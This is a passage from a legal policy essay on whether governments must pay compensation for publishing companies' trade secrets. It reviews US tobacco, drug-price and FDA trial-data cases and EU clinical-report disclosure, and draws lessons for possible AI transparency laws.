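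Selya's reasoning is more worrying for future AI disclosure laws than Torruella's because it doesn't depend on legal tradition, which a new industry mostly lacks. It would protect an AI developer's unpublished test logs from the day they were written, provided they qualified as trade secrets. The developer's claim over information it had kept to itself would then be equally strong with or without early confidentiality rules.

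Torruella objected that Selya's rule would endanger many existing statutes. The Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, allows the EPA to publish secret data when necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk. Selya answered that companies submitting data under such a law have fair warning. That answer works for companies that have already submitted data, but it doesn't explain why a company facing a new law of the same kind could not sue before submitting anything, as the tobacco companies did.

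Selya also argued that courts should extend the per se rule for land to trade secrets. Ten acres in Manhattan are worth more than ten acres in rural Maine because people will pay more for access, and a recipe for Marlboro cigarettes is worth more than one for prune juice for the same reason. In each case the value depends on the owner's right to exclude others. Because Selya had already found a regulatory taking under *Monsanto* and offered the per se argument as a further point, the case is weaker authority for an automatic rule than Musser's account suggests.

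### Why the whole provision fell

Judge Kermit Lipez agreed that publishing the complete lists would almost certainly be a taking, but he dissented because nothing required the state to publish them. The companies had brought a facial challenge, which is a claim that a law is invalid in all or nearly all of its applications. The department might choose to reveal only that a certain brand contained a certain harmful additive, which would give smokers useful information without helping a competitor copy the brand. A company could still sue if the department went further.

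The majority judges thought the companies had to sue before they complied, because under *Monsanto* a company that submits data knowing the government may publish it has no claim when the government does. The permanent injunction stopped Massachusetts from requiring brand-specific lists at all, even though the companies were already giving such lists to Texas in confidence.

Lipez thought it would "border on the absurd" to say that a company had consented to publication under rules that expressly preserved its right to resist it. He seems right about the regulations, which required the department to treat the lists as confidential until any timely lawsuit was over. Torruella also worried that outsiders might obtain the lists through the public records law, a question he left to the state courts. A statute that clearly preserved a company's right to sue after submitting its data would remove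 most of the majority's reason for deciding everything in advance.

Torruella acknowledged in a footnote that *Monsanto* normally rules out an injunction when the owner can sue for compensation afterward, but he let this one stand because Massachusetts had not raised the point on appeal. Musser says the court struck down the law because it provided no mechanism for compensation, although the footnote suggests that the outcome on this issue depended on the state's waiver. *Philip Morris* is therefore better evidence that a state may have to pay for publishing retained trade secrets than that courts will stop it from publishing them.

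### Fair information about a Kansas syrup

An older Supreme Court decision, *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), supported Massachusetts's position. The Court upheld a Kansas labeling law against a syrup maker's challenge, saying that a manufacturer has "no constitutional right to sell goods without giving to the purchaser fair information" about them. It added that a manufacturer's right to keep its compounds and processes secret is subject to the state's power to require a fair description of the product.

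Torruella read this narrowly. He reasoned that "fair information" might mean less than a complete recipe. Kansas wanted to prevent deception, and an incomplete list can deceive buyers, whereas Massachusetts wanted to protect health and could do that by naming the dangerous ingredients. He also found that the syrup, called "Mary Jane", had no secret formula to protect, because its label already listed the ingredients in order of quantity. Kansas objected that the label did not call the product a compound or say where the company made it.

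These facts make *Corn Products* a weak precedent on real secrets, because the case did not involve one. But the Court's language was broad, and the Ninth Circuit quoted the same passage in 2025 in support of a disclosure law.

Courts have therefore treated the lack of a confidentiality promise differently depending on who holds the information. Monsanto's claim to studies already in the government's files failed where the government had made no promise, but under *Philip Morris* general trade secret protection can be enough for information that only the company holds. Only the First Circuit has gone that far, and its two majority judges did not agree on why.

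### When the government offers something in return

Expectations matter less if disclosure is part of a bargain. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court treated data submitted after 1978 as the company's side of a voluntary exchange for permission to sell its pesticide. But it can be hard to decide what counts as a benefit the government can offer in such an exchange. A city can ask the sauce maker to list allergens in return for a food license. It is less clear that the city can treat permission to sell sauce at all as a benefit and demand the whole recipe in return.

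Lawyers make this objection under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from requiring people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a discretionary benefit that has little or no relationship to the property. In takings cases, that right is the right to compensation. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), where a state agency wanted public access across a property in return for a building permit. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* in a footnote, saying that the right to build on one's own land "cannot remotely be described as a 'governmental benefit'".

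Torruella relied on that footnote in the tobacco case. Pesticide companies had received a license, along with payment and exclusive-use rights for their data. Massachusetts offered tobacco companies only the chance to keep selling a legal product, which Torruella thought was more like building on one's own land. Selya called it a Hobson's choice because they had to either give up their secrets or leave a lucrative market.

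The Supreme Court returned to the question in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal program required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year, before they could sell the rest. The government cited *Monsanto* and called this a voluntary exchange. The Court disagreed, holding that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government may "hold hostage". But it distinguished the raisin program from a rule that makes sellers of hazardous substances disclose health, safety and environmental information. The government can therefore still rely on *Monsanto* for dangerous products, but will find it harder to do so for ordinary ones.

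*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) supports the same conclusion. The Court held that California took farmers' property when it gave union organizers a right to enter their land. To explain why ordinary inspections remain lawful, the Court cited *Monsanto* and said that the government may generally require reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit, license or registration. The case concerned physical entry, and the Ninth Circuit readily declined to extend it to information in *CDK Global v. Brnovich* (2021). The Ninth Circuit remarked that regulations commonly require companies to disclose information and that nobody thinks of such requirements as physical takings.

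*Horne* and *Cedar Point* protect owners strongly but leave room for disclosure requirements about a product's dangers. Neither case specifies how dangerous the product must be. These cases would give a legislature a much stronger argument for requiring AI developers to publish test results about bioweapons than for requiring them to explain their prices.

### Oregon's reports on drug prices

The next large case concerned a drug price transparency law that Oregon passed in 2018. The law applies to drugs that cost $100 or more for a month's supply and whose price rose by at least 10 percent over the previous year. The manufacturer must report its costs, sales revenue and profit for the drug, the highest prices paid in other countries, and the factors behind the increase. The state posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless it decides that the public interest requires disclosure.

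Companies used the trade secret exemption heavily. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), they had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020. The industry's trade association, PhRMA, put the total above 10,500 by the end of 2023. The state had never published any information that a company claimed as a trade secret.

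PhRMA sued anyway, in December 2019. Judge Michael Mosman ruled for the group on both its property and speech claims in early 2024. He found that all three *Penn Central* factors favored the companies and that *Monsanto* did not help Oregon, because the state gave them nothing in return. He declared that Oregon would violate the Takings Clause whenever it published a trade secret in the public interest without paying compensation at the same time. He did not issue an injunction because PhRMA had dropped its request for one.

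The Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025. Judge Lucy Koh, writing for the court, declined to apply the per se rule. The Supreme Court's only decision on the taking of trade secrets had used the *Penn Central* test. The per se rule came from a case about land, in which the Court had warned that new regulation might make personal property worthless. Koh also doubted that every publication would destroy all of a secret's value.

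She then found that none of the three factors supported PhRMA:

- **Expectations.** The federal government had regulated drugs since 1906, and several states had passed price transparency laws. Oregon's public records law had included a public-interest exception for trade secrets since 1973, and its trade secrets act since 1987. Companies that submitted reports under a law allowing publication were in the same position as Monsanto after 1978.
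- **Economic impact.** Many trade secrets are compilations, so Oregon might publish part of one and leave most of its value intact.
- **Character of the action.** The state could publish only after deciding that the public interest required it, and in some cases that interest might clearly outweigh the company's.

The facial nature of the challenge mattered a great deal to Koh, as it had to Lipez in 2002. PhRMA had to show that every publication would be a taking, so its challenge would fail if she could imagine some that would not be. She left companies free to sue over a particular publication. More broadly, she wrote that expectations of confidentiality may be particularly weak for information about a drug's health and safety, because governments have required its disclosure for so long.

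Koh also accepted access to the Oregon market as a sufficient benefit. Companies that valued their secrets more than that access could sell elsewhere, just as Monsanto could have sold its pesticides abroad. She conceded that PhRMA's argument from *Horne* and *Nollan* was "not entirely without support", but considered the heavily regulated drug market much closer to the pesticide market than to the raisin market in *Horne*.

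Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on speech, agreed that the takings challenge failed. According to the court's summary, he relied on Oregon's public-interest exception, which made it unreasonable to expect absolute protection. This is the firmest part of the decision because all three judges accepted it and it doesn't depend on how broadly a court defines a benefit. Oregon had reserved the right to publish decades before it passed the drug-price law.

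### The speech argument

Companies that object to disclosure can also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Mosman had held that Oregon's reporting rule also violated the First Amendment, partly because the state offered no data showing that the reports would lower prices.

Koh answered that Oregon had never claimed they would. Its purpose was to give buyers better information when they negotiated. The state is itself a large buyer and spent more than $1.3 billion in 2022 on prescription drugs for people in its Medicaid and children's health programs. Koh classified the reports as commercial speech, which receives less protection than political speech, and upheld the rule under intermediate scrutiny. That test asks whether a law directly advances a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. It helped Oregon that the state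 published the reports itself, because companies remained free to give the public their own account.

Koh had to distinguish two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024. One concerned a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might harm children, and the other a California law that made social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court had applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, to both laws because they forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. In Koh's view, a drug company that reports why it raised a price is instead describing a historical fact. Bea disagreed and would have held that the requirement to explain pricing fails strict scrutiny.

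A rule that requires AI developers to report the results of defined tests would probably be more like Oregon's law, but one that requires their opinion on how dangerous their models are to society could be compared to the California laws, depending on its wording.

### The request for Supreme Court review

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025, and in February 2026 PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to take it. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), PhRMA asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries "categorically lack" reasonable expectations in their trade secrets, and warns that the Ninth Circuit's approach would reach health care, energy and finance. In June the Court asked the federal government for its views on whether to hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. Georgetown Law's litigation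 tracker lists the petition as pending on its page *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*.

PhRMA overstates what the Ninth Circuit held. Koh wrote that expectations may differ significantly with the type of secret and the public interest involved, which seems inconsistent with a categorical rule. The petition is more persuasive on whether companies have a real choice. Oregon's law covers any manufacturer whose drug "is sold" in the state, so a company whose drugs reach Oregon through other sellers can't avoid the law by deciding not to do business there.

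The petition also argues that the decision conflicts with *Philip Morris*, which Koh's takings analysis does not mention. The two courts do disagree about the value of market access, since the First Circuit said that permission to sell a legal product was not enough and the Ninth Circuit said it was. The conflict over expectations is less clear, because Massachusetts had no equivalent of Oregon's explicit public-interest exception.

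The First Circuit has also become less protective of trade secrets since 2002. In *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), it upheld a Maine law that required pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that administer drug plans, to disclose conflicts of interest and some financial information to their clients. The controlling opinion said that companies in such a heavily regulated industry should have expected they might have to disclose trade secrets. In 2012 the court again said that heavy regulation substantially reduces an owner's expectations. *Rowe* involved disclosure to clients, so it leaves the tobacco ruling on public disclosure in place.

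If the Supreme Court takes the Oregon case, it could settle whether access to a market is a benefit that justifies publishing trade secrets. A ruling for PhRMA would make it harder for a state to require AI developers to publish secrets as a condition of offering a model there. The Court could also decide the case on Oregon's old public-interest exceptions and say little about market access.

### What the scholars disagree about

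Legal scholars have argued about *Monsanto* since 1984. Musser describes some as critical of treating information as constitutional property at all, and others as wholehearted supporters. The critics worry that when legislatures strengthen trade secret law, they also enlarge what the Takings Clause protects, so a statute meant to stop industrial espionage could obstruct a later transparency law.

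Part of the dispute is about what kind of right a trade secret is. Selya compared it to land and treated the power to exclude others as central, so publication by the government destroys the right just as seizure would. Massachusetts stressed that its law gave a remedy against private wrongdoers and had always allowed disclosure for the public good. If the right goes no further than that, the state takes nothing when it publishes for safety reasons. Musser notes that a federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners could not bring a constitutional claim against the government for infringing their patents. It seems odd that a company that publishes its invention in return for a patent may therefore have less protection under the Takings Clause than one that keeps its invention secret.

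Several intellectual property scholars argue that a government can defeat any takings claim over submitted information by not promising secrecy. Others reply that making a company give up its property rights to get a license is an unconstitutional condition, however clearly the law announces it. The cases support the first view when the product is dangerous and the government licenses it, as with pesticides. The second view is stronger when the company gets only permission to keep selling something that was already legal. Most AI developers in the United States are in that position, since no general licensing law requires them to get approval before releasing a model.

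## Drug test data in the United States: confidential by agency rule

Unlike most AI developers in the United States, drug companies work under a licensing system. The federal government has required approval for new drugs since 1938, and since 1962 a company has had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug works as well as that it is safe. Under *Monsanto*, the government could ask for a lot of disclosure in return for a license that valuable. The FDA nevertheless kept most of the trial data in its files secret for about half a century under its own regulations. When people sued for the data, the courts decided the leading cases under the Freedom of Information Act and hardly mentioned the Constitution.

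### The rules of 1974

The Freedom of Information Act took effect in 1967 and forced agencies to decide which of their files the public could see. The FDA issued its main disclosure regulations in 1974 and treated unpublished safety and effectiveness data as confidential. It copied its definition of a trade secret word for word from the Restatement of Torts, the same broad definition that courts later imposed on the EPA, over the agency's resistance, in the pesticide cases.

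Like the pesticide makers, the FDA worried mainly about competitors copying products, and it feared that letting companies rely on a rival's trials would discourage research. By the 1980s it was telling courts that the data were the submitting company's property.

Congress had not clearly asked for this much secrecy. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids officials to reveal information about "any method or process which as a trade secret is entitled to protection". Those words describe a manufacturing process much better than a count of patients who had heart attacks. When Congress gave the FDA more power over medical devices in 1976, a House committee noted that the meaning of "trade secret" was in litigation and left the question to the courts.

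### Lens implants and a narrower definition

The courts took up the issue in a case about the artificial lenses that surgeons implant in the eye after removing a cataract. The FDA let manufacturers keep selling the lenses while it collected data on their safety. In 1979 the Health Research Group of Public Citizen, a nonprofit consumer organization, asked for some of that data, including several thousand reports of adverse reactions. The FDA withheld the documents as trade secrets, and the trial court agreed.

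In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983), the D.C. Circuit rejected the FDA's definition of "trade secret" and limited the term under Exemption 4 to secrets about how a business makes its product. A log of eye infections does not describe how to make a lens, so the reports fell outside the narrower definition.

The court reasoned that the Restatement definition would classify "virtually all undisclosed health and safety testing data" as trade secrets. It would also leave Exemption 4's separate category for confidential commercial information nearly empty. The judges asked the government's lawyer for an example of information that would fall only in that category under the FDA's rule, and the lawyer couldn't give one. The court added that the Restatement was written for disputes over misconduct, such as an employee leaving with a customer list, so it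 gives little help in deciding what the public should know about a medical device.

The court still upheld the withholding of most of the records Public Citizen sought, and sent seven documents back for further review. The manufacturers had a commercial interest in the reports because they needed them to get approval, so the reports could qualify as confidential commercial information. The old test of substantial competitive harm still applied, and the manufacturers submitted an expert report and depositions to meet it, which Public Citizen did not properly contest.

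The change of category made some difference. A trade secret is exempt without further inquiry, while the owner of commercial information had to prove harm from competitors using the data. Harm from bad publicity or unhappy customers did not count. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction a year later in *Monsanto*.

The D.C. Circuit said its definition of a trade secret applied only to Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. A clinical study can therefore fall outside that definition and still be a trade secret under state law, which is the law that matters for the Takings Clause.

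### The exit that Congress built in 1984

In 1984 Congress made it much easier to get generic copies of human drugs approved. The same act required the FDA to release a drug's safety and effectiveness data on request in certain situations, such as when a company has given up seeking approval or the FDA has approved a generic version (21 U.S.C. § 355(l)). The FDA could withhold the data only if "extraordinary circumstances" justified it. As written, the provision should have made public the data on a great many older drugs.

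Section 355(l) seems to have changed little. A count of the releases under it is hard to find, but the FDA argued in court in the late 1990s that the section let it withhold anything it could withhold under Exemption 4. If that was right, the provision gave the public almost nothing that it didn't already have.

The argument arose from another Public Citizen request, this time for records of drug trials that had stopped because patients died or suffered serious injuries, or because animal tests raised safety concerns. The FDA found 14 matching files from 1990 to 1993. The appeal concerned five of them, all from the drug company Schering. The trial judge had ordered the FDA to release all the disputed documents under section 355(l).

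Without deciding whether the FDA's reading was correct, the D.C. Circuit held in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food & Drug Administration* (1999) that section 355(l) covers only data in an application to sell a drug, not data in the earlier application to begin human trials. A company that abandons a drug after the first patients are hurt usually never applies to sell it, so the provision missed many of the trials that Public Citizen most wanted to see.

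That left Exemption 4. Public Citizen argued that the court should weigh the harm to Schering against the benefit to public health, since other companies might unknowingly repeat a dangerous trial. The majority refused, saying that Congress had already struck that balance when it wrote the exemption and that the only public interest that counts under the act is learning what the government is doing. It treated sparing patients in another company's trial as a side benefit. The court added that the FDA would know about the danger and could stop a rival from starting such a trial. That is a fair point, but Public Citizen wanted the records partly to find out whether the FDA could be relied on to do that.

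Judge Merrick Garland agreed with the result but objected that the parties had barely argued this question. He wrote that under the majority's rule, even if disclosure were the only way to save lives, "that would count for nothing" against a company's showing of competitive harm. He also pointed to two earlier decisions in which the same court had balanced the public interest under another part of the Exemption 4 test.

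Schering won only part of the case. For the fifth file, its affidavit offered only general statements that release would hurt the company, and the court ordered the FDA to hand over the documents. In 1999 a company still had to explain with some precision how a competitor would use the data.

### When the agency's promise makes the data confidential

The Supreme Court removed that burden twenty years later in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had sought to learn how much each grocery store received from food stamps. Six justices joined the opinion, which replaced the harm requirement with a test of whether the information was customarily kept private and given to the government under an assurance of privacy.

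The Court did not need to decide whether the assurance is essential, because the government had given one. The Congressional Research Service, in *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019), noted that the boundaries of the new test were still undefined. If an assurance is essential, an agency can keep its files open by declining to give one. Otherwise, a company's own secrecy could be enough to exempt its data, even if the agency has promised nothing. Varadarajan (2021) predicted in a law review article that the decision would "dramatically expand" what businesses can keep from public view.

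The effect on drug data showed up in a dispute over Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease in boys. Its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, relied on two studies of the same twelve patients. The FDA reviewers who assessed the application unanimously recommended against approval. Janet Woodcock, head of the FDA's drug center, overrode them, and the commissioner upheld her decision in September 2016. Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, then asked for the study reports. The FDA produced more than 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the reports.

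In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit upheld the redactions. Seife no longer disputed that the passages fell within Exemption 4, but the court addressed the point briefly in a footnote. It found that Sarepta had given the data to the government under an assurance of privacy provided by the FDA's regulations.

So the agency's secrecy rule helped make the data exempt from a statute that Congress wrote to open agency files. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit had warned against something similar, saying that agencies cannot change the statute through promises of confidentiality. Since *Argus Leader*, such a promise has been part of the definition of confidential information. An early assurance from a government body can therefore keep information from the public for decades without creating any property right. But the footnote wasn't necessary to the decision, and other courts might read the regulations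 differently.

Seife relied mainly on a 2016 amendment that lets an agency withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. The government replied that the protected interest was confidentiality itself. The court rejected this, because any disclosure would then count as harm and the amendment would have no effect. It held that the agency must foresee harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests.

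The court still required only that some harm would follow from disclosure, however small. One of Seife's own experts, a former FDA official, had said that the study results would have a "small incremental value to competitors", and the court treated this as support for Sarepta. The court said the dispute inside the FDA was concerning, but that the act has no exception for disclosures that would serve public health.

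### What the files showed about antidepressants

Companies can publish their trials in medical journals whether or not the FDA releases them, so secrecy matters most when they publish only some of their trials. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues studied this for antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve drugs, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

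The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, three were published as such, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a way that, in the authors' opinion, conveyed a positive result.

A doctor reading the journals would therefore have found that 94 percent of the trials were positive, while the FDA judged 51 percent positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did, though the drugs still beat placebo in the full set.

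Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the bad results or journals had rejected them. Their numbers measure selective publication, and the FDA's rules were only one of its causes. But those rules kept the full trial reports from outsiders who could have noticed the gap earlier. Turner and colleagues could make the comparison only because the FDA released its reviewers' assessments of drugs it had approved.

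### A property right in chicken medicine

One drug case did raise a constitutional question directly. It concerned Garasol, a Schering injection that protects day-old chicks from bacteria. The patent expired in 1980, and a small company, Tri-Bio Laboratories, applied to sell a copy. Tri-Bio ran no safety trials of its own and referred the FDA to Schering's. The FDA refused to consider them. The 1984 law on generics covered only human drugs, and since 1971 an FDA regulation had promised makers of animal drugs that the agency would not use their data for someone else's application without written permission.

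In *Tri-bio Laboratories, Inc. v. United States of America* (1987), the Third Circuit sided with the FDA. The promise of confidentiality in *Monsanto* had come from a statute, but the Third Circuit held that a regulation could create an equally reasonable expectation. The rule had been in force for years when Schering relied on it, and the agency had applied it consistently. The court concluded that using the data for Tri-Bio would be a taking. It found no sign that Congress meant to pay for such a taking, so it read the existing statute as forbidding the FDA to use the data.

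Here a confidentiality rule did create a property right, even though an agency wrote the rule without any guarantee from Congress. This is good evidence for the third premise of Hattingh's argument, that early protection can create lasting expectations. But *Tri-Bio* concerned a rival's reliance on the data, not publication. The FDA was also defending its own policy and had no wish to use Schering's studies, so nobody in the case was trying to overcome the rule for the government.

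Congress also soon acted despite the right. The court had said that balancing these interests was a task for legislators, and in November 1988, less than a year after the decision, Congress passed the *Generic Animal Drug and Patent Term Restoration Act* (1988). The act created a shorter approval route for generic animal drugs and allowed patent extensions for the companies that had developed the originals.

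It is unclear how far *Tri-Bio* would protect human drug data from publication. Under section 355(l), companies have been on notice since 1984 that the FDA may have to release their data once a drug is abandoned or a generic arrives. A company would have trouble saying that it expected data submitted since then to stay secret permanently, even though the agency seldom acted on the provision. In *Monsanto*'s terms, the law contains a reservation, and the Supreme Court did not ask in that case whether the EPA had regularly published data.

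A takings claim over drug data is still possible if the FDA discloses something outside those rules. Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued the United States for compensation, alleging, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the FDA had improperly given its confidential information to companies seeking to sell generic versions of its drugs. In January 2024, part of the takings claim survived the government's motion to dismiss. Vanda's alleged loss is closer to the one recognized in *Monsanto* than a loss from public disclosure would be, because the information allegedly went straight to competitors.

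### Trial results on a public website

Congress reduced the secrecy of trial results with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The act requires companies to post summary results for most drug trials beyond the earliest phase on ClinicalTrials.gov, a website run by the National Institutes of Health. The results are mostly tables showing how many people took part, how they did on the trial's main measures and what side effects they had. Congress required companies to post results for approved products and left the Department of Health and Human Services to decide whether they should also do so for products that the FDA had not approved.

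In 2016 the department decided that companies should have to publish the results of trials of unapproved products. Companies objected that this would reveal valuable information about drugs still in development, and some of the objections invoked the Takings Clause. The department rejected them, and its rule leaves very little basis for a takings claim. For unapproved products, it covers only trials that finished collecting their main data on or after January 18, 2017, when the rule took effect. A company that finished a trial after that date knew that it would have to publish. A company that had started its trial before the rule could at least tell from the 2007 act that such a rule might come.

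The department also limited what competitors could gain. A company posts summaries instead of the full trial report, and it may redact trade secrets from the trial protocol it posts with them. A company still seeking approval can delay posting results by up to two more years. These provisions reduce the economic loss, which is another of the *Penn Central* factors.

The department may have been more cautious than it had to be. It had excused companies from posting results for older trials of products that the FDA approved only after the trial ended. Seife and another plaintiff challenged this, and in 2020 a federal judge in New York held that the 2007 act required companies to post those results.

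Not everyone complied with the disclosure law. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. About 41 percent had posted them on time, and about 64 percent had posted them at all. Weak enforcement seems to have been a bigger obstacle to disclosure than the Takings Clause.

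### The rejection letters

The FDA's latest reversal concerns complete response letters, which it sends to companies when it decides that it can't approve an application in its current form. Each letter lists what is wrong with the application. For decades the FDA treated these letters as confidential, and companies chose how much to tell investors and patients.

In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters. Companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, and the agency did not act on the proposal. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases about them. The letters gave 687 reasons for refusing approval, and the press releases reflected 93 of them, about 14 percent.

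Josh Morrison, president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, recounts this history in *An Incomplete Response* (Life Science Leader, October 2026). He quotes Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who considered publishing the letters and decided against it: "Issue for us was never industry objections; it was FDA resources." Someone has to read every letter and remove the trade secrets, which Gottlieb said would take a lot of people. The EPA made a similar complaint about its pesticide files in the 1970s.

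In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024, which it had already released with the files of approved drugs. The larger change came in September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. According to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), letters of this kind had never been public before. The FDA left most of the clinical and statistical criticism readable and blacked out most of the manufacturing details.

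FDA sets out its legal case on its database page, *Complete Response Letters*. It relies on the Freedom of Information Act, its own disclosure regulations and section 355(l), the 1984 provision it had once read narrowly. Section 355(l) fits a letter about an abandoned application fairly well, but it is a poor fit for a pending application because the company is still seeking approval.

The first reason the FDA gave for publishing was that drug developers could avoid "blind alleys and common missteps". In 1999 the D.C. Circuit had refused to consider nearly the same benefit when Public Citizen raised it. A court applying Exemption 4 can't weigh that benefit, but an agency can when deciding what to publish on its own initiative, as long as it redacts what other laws protect.

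The main objection to the policy has been based on administrative law. According to *Expert*, a news report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), the lawyer Eva Temkin told a conference in June 2026 that publishing letters for unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies change their rules. A federal agency has to follow its regulations until it amends them, so the 1974 approach could restrict the FDA without giving any company a property right. The FDA can remove that restriction by writing a new rule, which is much cheaper than paying compensation.

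The FDA seems aware of the problem. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the agency's rulemaking plans for 2026 include a rule to enable proactive release of the letters. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor that analyzed the database, gave October 2026 as the target for a proposal that would clarify and expand the commissioner's discretion to publish.

In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition for an unnamed drug manufacturer. Its main procedural request was that the FDA warn companies before publishing their letters, so that they could contest the redactions. The FDA paused the releases. It confirmed the pause in July and published 16 more letters within days, according to BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026). IntuitionLabs counted 458 letters in the database on August 13.

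On October 2 the agency published a plan for further openness, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). Six weeks later, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency appeared to have again stopped releasing the letters. Public reports of the dispute mention a petition and lawyers' objections, but no court order or claim for compensation.

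## Drug and pesticide studies in the European Union: courts on the side of disclosure

The FDA's European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), also refused to release companies' trial reports until 2010. It then reversed its policy, drug companies sued to keep their reports secret, and in 2020 the EU's highest court ruled against them. Pesticide makers are even less able to keep their studies secret. The EMA's earlier secrecy did not help the drug companies, partly because of how EU law treats files held by public bodies and partly because it protects companies' investments in other ways.

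### A right of access with exceptions

Like the Freedom of Information Act, the EU's main access law, Regulation 1049/2001, gives the public a right to documents, with listed exceptions. It covers documents that EU bodies write or receive from companies, and a 2004 law applies it to the files of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The EMA must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If the exception covers only part of a document, the agency must release the rest.

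EU courts read these exceptions narrowly. The General Court (2018), the EU's lower court, explained in a drug case that an institution refusing access must say how disclosure could "specifically and actually" harm the protected interest, and that the harm must be reasonably foreseeable. American law now also requires some foreseeable commercial harm, but the D.C. Circuit refused in 1999 to weigh that harm against the benefit to patients. The EU regulation requires officials to weigh the two.

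### Two obesity drugs

In June 2007 researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre, a Danish health research center, asked the EMA for the trial reports and protocols on two obesity drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. They believed that biased reporting of drug trials was common and wanted to do their own analysis. The EMA refused, saying its policy was not to disclose original data from companies' applications.

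The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The EMA defended its refusal by citing the TRIPS agreement, a World Trade Organization treaty that requires members to protect certain drug and pesticide test data against unfair commercial use. It also cited the workload, because the papers on one of the drugs filled about 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages each.

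The Ombudsman's staff inspected the files and found nothing about the drugs' composition and no other commercially confidential information. In May 2010 the Ombudsman recommended release. The EMA agreed in August, and in November it adopted a new policy of refusing access only where one of the regulation's exceptions applied. The researchers received the reports on February 1, 2011, according to The Independent's *Drug regulator accused of harming patients with secrecy*. Rimonabant was off the market by then.

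This required no change in the law. The access regulation had been in force since 2001, and the EMA began to apply its exceptions more narrowly.

### AbbVie and InterMune go to court

Two American companies, AbbVie and InterMune, brought the first legal challenge to the new policy in early 2013. AbbVie wanted to stop the agency from releasing three clinical study reports on Humira, its widely sold anti-inflammatory drug, and argued that the reports were entirely confidential. On April 25 the president of the General Court blocked the release until the court could hear the full case, because the case raised complex questions of principle. By the end of that month the agency had released more than 1.9 million pages under the policy, according to the European Medicines Agency (2013).

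The order also affected other companies' files. The EMA announced that it would continue to grant access and would consider similar requests case by case. But *European drug agency's attempts to improve transparency stalled by legal action* (2013), a BMJ news article, reported that the agency was refusing requests for trial data on other drugs after its lawyers warned of more lawsuits. Hattingh's argument predicts this kind of hesitation, which came from a temporary order, before any court had decided whether the reports were confidential.

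In November 2013 the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set aside both orders. AbbVie had not shown that serious and irreparable harm was likely, and the vice-president wanted proof for each item the company considered confidential. In InterMune's case, according to Taylor Wessing's *Publication of and access to clinical-trial data*, the court rejected the idea that harm to a fundamental right is irreparable by definition. But it accepted that disclosing the disputed passages could cause serious and irreparable harm.

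AbbVie then settled, and in April 2014 the EMA released redacted versions of the reports. The Ombudsman doubted that the redactions were justified and sent the agency 75 questions about them. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR*, the usual reason for a redaction was that the passage was relevant to an ongoing development program. The Ombudsman objected that accepting this reason without evidence would let a company judge its own claims. Hattingh had the same objection to the draft AI bills. By the time the EMA answered the questions, it had given much of the redacted material to a researcher who asked for the same reports.

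### Publication without a request

In 2014 the EMA went further and decided to publish clinical reports itself. Citeline's *Wait over for landmark EMA policy on trial data access* reported that the policy covered applications submitted after January 1, 2015, and that the agency would publish the reports after approval. The start date gave companies notice, much like the American department's decision to limit its 2016 rule on unapproved products to later trials.

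Companies can propose redactions, but the EMA holds that most of the data in a clinical report is not commercially confidential. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* reported that the agency had rejected most of the redactions companies proposed. In the same article, a Janssen official advised protecting secrets by leaving them out of the report.

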